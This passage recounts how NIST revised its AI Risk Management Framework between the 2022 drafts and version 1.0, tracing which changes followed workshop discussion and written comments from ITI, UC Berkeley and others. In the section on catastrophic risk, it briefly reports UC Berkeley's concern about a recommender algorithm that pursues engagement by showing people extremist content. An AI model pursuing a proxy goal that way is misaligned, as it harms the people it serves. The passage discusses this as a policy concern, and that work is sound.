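NIST moved Govern from last to first in the framework's list of functions. The new order was consistent with NIST's statement in March that the other functions assumed "a governance structure is in place". Neither Wiley nor the Bipartisan Policy Center reports that anyone at the workshop asked for the change.

The Playbook replaced a planned Practice Guide. ITI had argued that organisations could not put the framework into practice without such a guide, but NIST had announced the guide before the workshop. In August, the Playbook covered only the Govern and Map functions.

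In a new appendix, NIST explained how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. For example, training data can become out of date, and it is harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail. NIST also said that existing privacy and security frameworks cannot adequately manage bias. ITI and the Chamber had both asked how the AI RMF fit with NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, and NIST partly answered them in the appendix.

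NIST also made smaller changes, adding outcomes on environmental impact and on risks from other companies' software, and describing the framework as "pro-innovation". It rejected ITI's request for a fifth function, Respond, for dealing with incidents. Under Map, the initial draft had included the outcome that a system's benefits outweigh its risks. The ACM committee objected that this read like an assumption, and NIST replaced it with an outcome about how organisations should compare the two. The new wording is more neutral, but it no longer requires the benefits to outweigh the risks.

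The closest thing to an official explanation of the changes is a FedScoop report based on information from a NIST spokesperson. According to the report, NIST consulted experts, held workshops and invited comments before adding the section on audience and the explanation of software risks. The report credits outside input only in general, so none of the evidence in the table is strong. "Fair" means attendees reported a dispute at the workshop and NIST then changed the text. "Weak" means the change matches written comments, a panel's topic or NIST's general statement. "Very weak" means NIST had already planned the change, or neither attendee account mentions a request for it.

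| Subject | Initial draft, March 2022 | Second draft, August 2022 | Evidence that the workshop contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Three classes of characteristics | Seven characteristics | Weak: ITI and others criticised the classes in letters |
| Audience | Four stakeholder groups | OECD "AI actors" | Fair: Wiley reported the dispute, and NIST credited outside input |
| Definition of AI | Processes that learn from data | Systems that generate outputs for human objectives, adapted from the OECD and ISO | Fair: Wiley reported the dispute, but the ACM committee also asked for a wider definition in writing |
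| Risk | Negative in the main definition; "inversely related" to trustworthiness | Good or bad consequences; inverse relationship removed | Fair: Wiley reported the dispute, and the Bipartisan Policy Center put its objection in writing |
| Human in the loop | Oversight mentioned in passing | A box on the limits of human oversight | Weak: a panel discussed it, but NIST chose the topic |
| Order of functions | Govern last | Govern first | Very weak: neither attendee account mentions a request |
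| Companion guide | Practice Guide planned | Draft Playbook for Govern and Map | Very weak: NIST had already planned a guide |
| AI and software risks | No separate explanation | New appendix | Weak: FedScoop reported only that NIST had consulted widely |

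## October 2022: the second draft and version 1.0

The third workshop opened on 18 October 2022, when little time was left to debate the framework's content. Written comments on the second draft had closed on 29 September, and NIST planned to publish version 1.0 in January. NIST (2022) called the event a "capstone workshop" to review the feedback so far and discuss next steps.

NIST also needed practical advice, because it had drafted Playbook guidance only for Govern and Map. A spokesperson told FedScoop (2022) that feedback on this early version would help NIST complete it. According to NIST's agenda, panels on the first day discussed how the AI RMF fit with other approaches and what a Profile was. In that day's last session, Courtney Lang of ITI spent an hour questioning six members of the NIST team about what they had heard. ITI had sent NIST 12 recommendations on the second draft. The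 second day had a panel on each of the four functions.

Little of what people said at the workshop has been published. NIST's event page has an agenda but no summary, and Wiley's *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework* only previewed the event. The arguments below therefore come from written comments, although ITI and UC Berkeley also had speakers at the workshop.

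### Whether to follow international standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission were about to publish ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on managing AI risk. ITI asked NIST to adopt its terms, or at least to show which parts of the two documents matched. It argued that organisations would otherwise duplicate work and interpret key terms differently. ITI understood that NIST didn't want to rely on unfinished standards, but pointed out that this one had reached its final draft and was due in January 2023, the same month as version 1.0.

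Another commenter drafted a new section for NIST, with a table comparing the two documents. The commenter also saw advantages in NIST's own structure because a broader audience could understand it, Profiles could adapt it to particular uses, and NIST could update it quickly.

The two commenters matched the documents differently, which suggests that the task was harder than it looked. In ISO's process, an organisation identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks in a single step called risk assessment. ITI equated this step with NIST's Measure function, while the other commenter put identification and analysis under Map. NIST's text partly supports the other commenter, since one outcome under Map is to estimate how likely and how large each impact is. A bank that already followed ISO's process would have to divide risk assessment between two functions.

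NIST gave the subject its own panel, whose speakers included Greg Cannon of Amazon Web Services and representatives of a Singaporean government agency and Canada's standards council. Four of the six readings NIST suggested for the panel were ISO documents, including the new guidance.

The final text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), keeps the four functions and does not cite ISO/IEC 23894. NIST also removed a table from the second draft that matched its trustworthiness characteristics with terms from the OECD, the proposed EU AI Act and a US executive order, and instead published a crosswalk, a separate document for such comparisons. ITI had suggested a later mapping exercise as a fallback. A separate document is also easier to update when a standard changes.

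NIST followed ISO more closely in its definitions. The second draft had presented its definition of "safe" as a quotation from an ISO document, but a commenter could not find the phrase about "physical or psychological harm" in the original. NIST removed the phrase, so the quotation is now accurate but no longer mentions psychological harm.

### What a Profile is and who should write one

NIST described two kinds of Profile in the second draft. A use-case Profile applies the Core to a setting such as hiring. A temporal Profile describes how an organisation or sector manages AI risk now (a Current Profile) or how it wants to (a Target Profile). If a bank tests its loan model only before launch but wants to test it every three months, comparing its Current and Target Profiles would reveal the gap and help the bank estimate the staff it needs.

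NIST provided no template for Profiles and invited anyone to contribute them. In its comments on the draft, Avanade doubted that Profiles would help much, because even organisations in similar fields have very different needs and goals. It preferred a few case studies. This is a reasonable objection to a Profile for a whole industry, but it matters less when an organisation uses a Profile to compare its own current and target practices.

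ITI wanted NIST to help companies write Profiles for uses including hiring, lending, health benefits, drug development and content moderation. It also wanted examples for organisations that build their own models and for those that buy them.

Companies know their own systems best, but they also have an interest in setting easy targets. NIST's definition of a use-case Profile does little to prevent this, because it is based on the "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources" of the organisation using the framework. A civil rights group writing a Profile for housing might give more weight to complaints from rejected tenants than a landlord would.

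NIST invited different kinds of organizations that might write Profiles to its panel on them: American Express, the National Fair Housing Alliance, UC Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Version 1.0 kept both kinds of Profile and still provided no template. It also added cross-sectoral Profiles, for technologies or activities that many industries share, such as large language models. A hospital and a bank that use the same language model could start from the same Profile.

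This addition suits the general-purpose models that UC Berkeley had worried about since 2021, but there is no direct evidence that the panel prompted it. NIST itself published a Profile for generative AI in July 2024.

### How far to address catastrophic risk

In 2021, UC Berkeley researchers had warned of widespread failures. NIST mentioned catastrophic risks in the concept paper that December, dropped them from the initial draft, and restored them in the second draft as one reason to stop developing or deploying a system. It did not restore the concept paper's mention of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

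UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) urged NIST to keep the passage on stopping. Its five signatories included Anthony Barrett, who sat on the Profiles panel three weeks later. They noted that NIST's information security guidance already had a category for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

They also asked NIST to expand the Playbook's guidance on large-scale harm. They were concerned that a small risk can build up over time. For example, a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. A company that plans one year ahead could easily ignore such a risk. They were also concerned about badly specified goals, as when a social media algorithm learns to increase engagement by showing people extremist content.

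ITI did not ask NIST to remove the passage, but it argued that a lack of data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. It asked NIST to state that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily high or infinite. ITI's position is hard to reconcile with UC Berkeley's, because catastrophes are rare and there may be little data on them until one happens.

NIST responded in version 1.0 that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that it is "either a high or low risk". By adding "or low", NIST also cautioned companies against treating a lack of data as evidence that a risk is low.

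NIST kept the passage on stopping but edited it:

| Second draft | Version 1.0 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "In some cases" | "In cases" | Firmer |
| "the highest risk" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | Clearer, since an organisation's highest risk may still be small |
| Three situations in which to stop | The same situations, introduced by "such as" | Broader, since they are now examples |
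| "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | Narrower, since minor harms no longer count |
| Stop until risks are "sufficiently mitigated" | Stop until risks are "sufficiently managed" | Weaker, since managing a risk can include transferring or accepting it |

The last change matters most because a company that buys insurance against a disaster transfers some of its own risk but leaves the public in as much danger as before. Organisations still decide for themselves which risks are unacceptable, unless a law or industry rule specifies them.

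NIST never restored the concept paper's point about aligning powerful AI. UC Berkeley had also asked NIST to keep an opening statement that AI systems may have emergent properties, meaning behaviour that developers did not plan or predict. NIST cut the statement but kept a similar point about large pre-trained models in an appendix.

The workshop may have helped keep the passage on stopping in the framework. The only reading NIST suggested for the Profiles panel was a section of Barrett and colleagues' paper on catastrophic risks. But the passage was already in the August draft, and UC Berkeley had defended it in writing before the workshop.

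### What else changed in version 1.0

Both versions of the Core have 19 categories, but NIST increased the number of specific outcomes from 60 to 72. Govern, Measure and Manage gained four each, and Map stayed at 18. The new outcomes include keeping an inventory of AI systems, retiring systems safely, monitoring pre-trained models and checking that the people who operate a system are competent.

**People affected by AI.** Version 1.0 adds an outcome calling for a process through which users and affected communities can report problems and appeal decisions. The second draft had mentioned appeals only as part of monitoring plans. Another new outcome calls for telling affected communities about incidents and errors. But NIST weakened the outcome on consulting these communities about assessments, which now applies only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A person refused a loan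 might be able to appeal, but a bank with a high tolerance for risk could decide not to consult people like them beforehand.

NIST kept all seven trustworthiness characteristics but moved fairness from third to last in the list and renamed it from "fair and bias is managed" to "fair with harmful bias managed". The new name fits NIST's view that not all bias is bad. NIST also explained that validity and reliability underlie the other characteristics, and that accountability and transparency relate to all of them.

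NIST softened its language on bias in version 1.0. The second draft had described AI as amplifying harm at a speed and scale "far beyond the traditional discriminatory practices" of people and institutions, which one commenter called alarmist. Version 1.0 says only that AI can "potentially increase the speed and scale of biases". But it also says organisations should evaluate fairness and bias in general, whereas the equivalent outcome in the second draft covered only computational bias.

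**Risks and benefits.** NIST now often wrote "negative risk" when it meant possible harm, which cleared up much of the confusion in the earlier drafts. It also dropped the outcome on comparing benefits with impacts. Avanade had called the outcome's wording imprecise because NIST also counted benefits as impacts. NIST still advised organisations to weigh risks, costs and benefits before deploying a system, but moved this advice to the main text.

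NIST moved its discussion of human oversight from a box in the main text to a new Appendix C. In August it had written that organisations "must" understand how far staff have the power and incentive to challenge a system. In version 1.0 it wrote that this question "requires further studies". But it also added outcomes to the Core on defining oversight roles and processes, so organisations have more to do.

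Appendix D lists the framework's ten attributes, which had been near the front of the second draft. NIST wrote that they had "remained intact" since work began, but this is an overstatement because the concept paper listed eight and NIST added "pro-innovation" later.

ITI asked for a separate Respond function for the third time. NIST again declined, but it added an outcome on responding to previously unknown risks. NIST also still offered no criteria for judging how risky a use is, despite ITI's repeated requests. UC Berkeley wanted organisations to plan a response to every risk they identify, because some smaller risks take few resources to fix. NIST limited the response-planning outcome to high-priority risks.

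Several of NIST's edits closely match the letters. In the table below, "strong" means NIST used distinctive wording from a letter. "Fair" means a letter asked for something similar and NIST wrote its own version. "Weak" means the only link is an earlier letter, a panel's topic or a suggested reading, and "very weak" means the comments discussed here contain no such request.

| Change in version 1.0 | Evidence that outside input contributed |
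|---|---|
| Risk management "will be enhanced by" tracking emergent risks; in August, NIST wrote only that organisations "will want to" track them | Strong: UC Berkeley supplied the wording |
| Security includes "abuse or misuse" of a model | Strong: UC Berkeley supplied the wording |
| Organisations show that a system "to be deployed" is safe, not one already in use | Strong: UC Berkeley supplied the wording |
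| There is no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" | Strong: ITI supplied the wording |
| Developers should test different transparency tools | Strong: ITI used nearly the same wording |
| Organisations need a human baseline to compare AI with | Fair: ITI asked for this |
| Retiring a system has its own outcome | Fair: ITI asked for more on this stage |
| A roadmap lists priorities for further work | Fair: ITI asked for one |
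| Affected people can report problems and appeal | Weak: the Bipartisan Policy Center had raised the gap in its letter on the initial draft |
| Measurements can be "oversimplified" or "gamed" | Weak: a reading for the Measure panel was about over-reliance on metrics |
| Profiles can cover several sectors | Weak: the workshop had a panel on Profiles |
| Fairness comes last among the characteristics | Very weak: no request |
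| Existing guidance cannot deal with generative AI | Very weak: no request, and OpenAI released ChatGPT after the workshop, on 30 November 2022 |

All the strong evidence concerns letters that NIST received before the workshop. Speakers may have repeated the same points in October, but the letters are enough to explain these edits.

### How participants judged the framework

ITI was pleased with the direction of the second draft and expected the framework to be useful around the world. UC Berkeley praised NIST for removing the three confusing classes of characteristics and for covering risks from other companies' software. Both wanted further changes but did not question the basic design.

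Avanade was more critical, arguing that the seven characteristics mixed properties of a system with human values and safeguards, so organisations couldn't measure them all in the same way or easily rank the risks. It asked how a company should compare the risk of inaccurate financial reporting with the risk of unfairly denying someone a loan. NIST never fully answered this. In version 1.0, it advised organisations to rank risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and acknowledged that trade-offs between characteristics depend on values.

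EPIC's 2021 objection that companies had weak incentives to comply also still applied. NIST partly conceded the point, writing that use of the AI RMF alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives", and left organisations to create them. NIST promised to develop ways to evaluate whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, so NIST released version 1.0 without evidence that the framework does this.

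### Whether version 1.0 still stands

Version 1.0 was still the current text in NIST's most recent notices from 2026, but a revision was under way. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The main text of version 1.0 never uses the words "misinformation" or "climate change", so the clearest target is the third category under Govern, on workforce diversity and inclusion. The change could also affect the outcome on environmental impact. NIST has continued to build on the framework, releasing a concept note for a Profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. The revision may also bring new vocabulary, since NIST (2026) used the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" in a November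 bulletin about a separate draft report on attacks on machine learning, though the bulletin doesn't mention the AI RMF.
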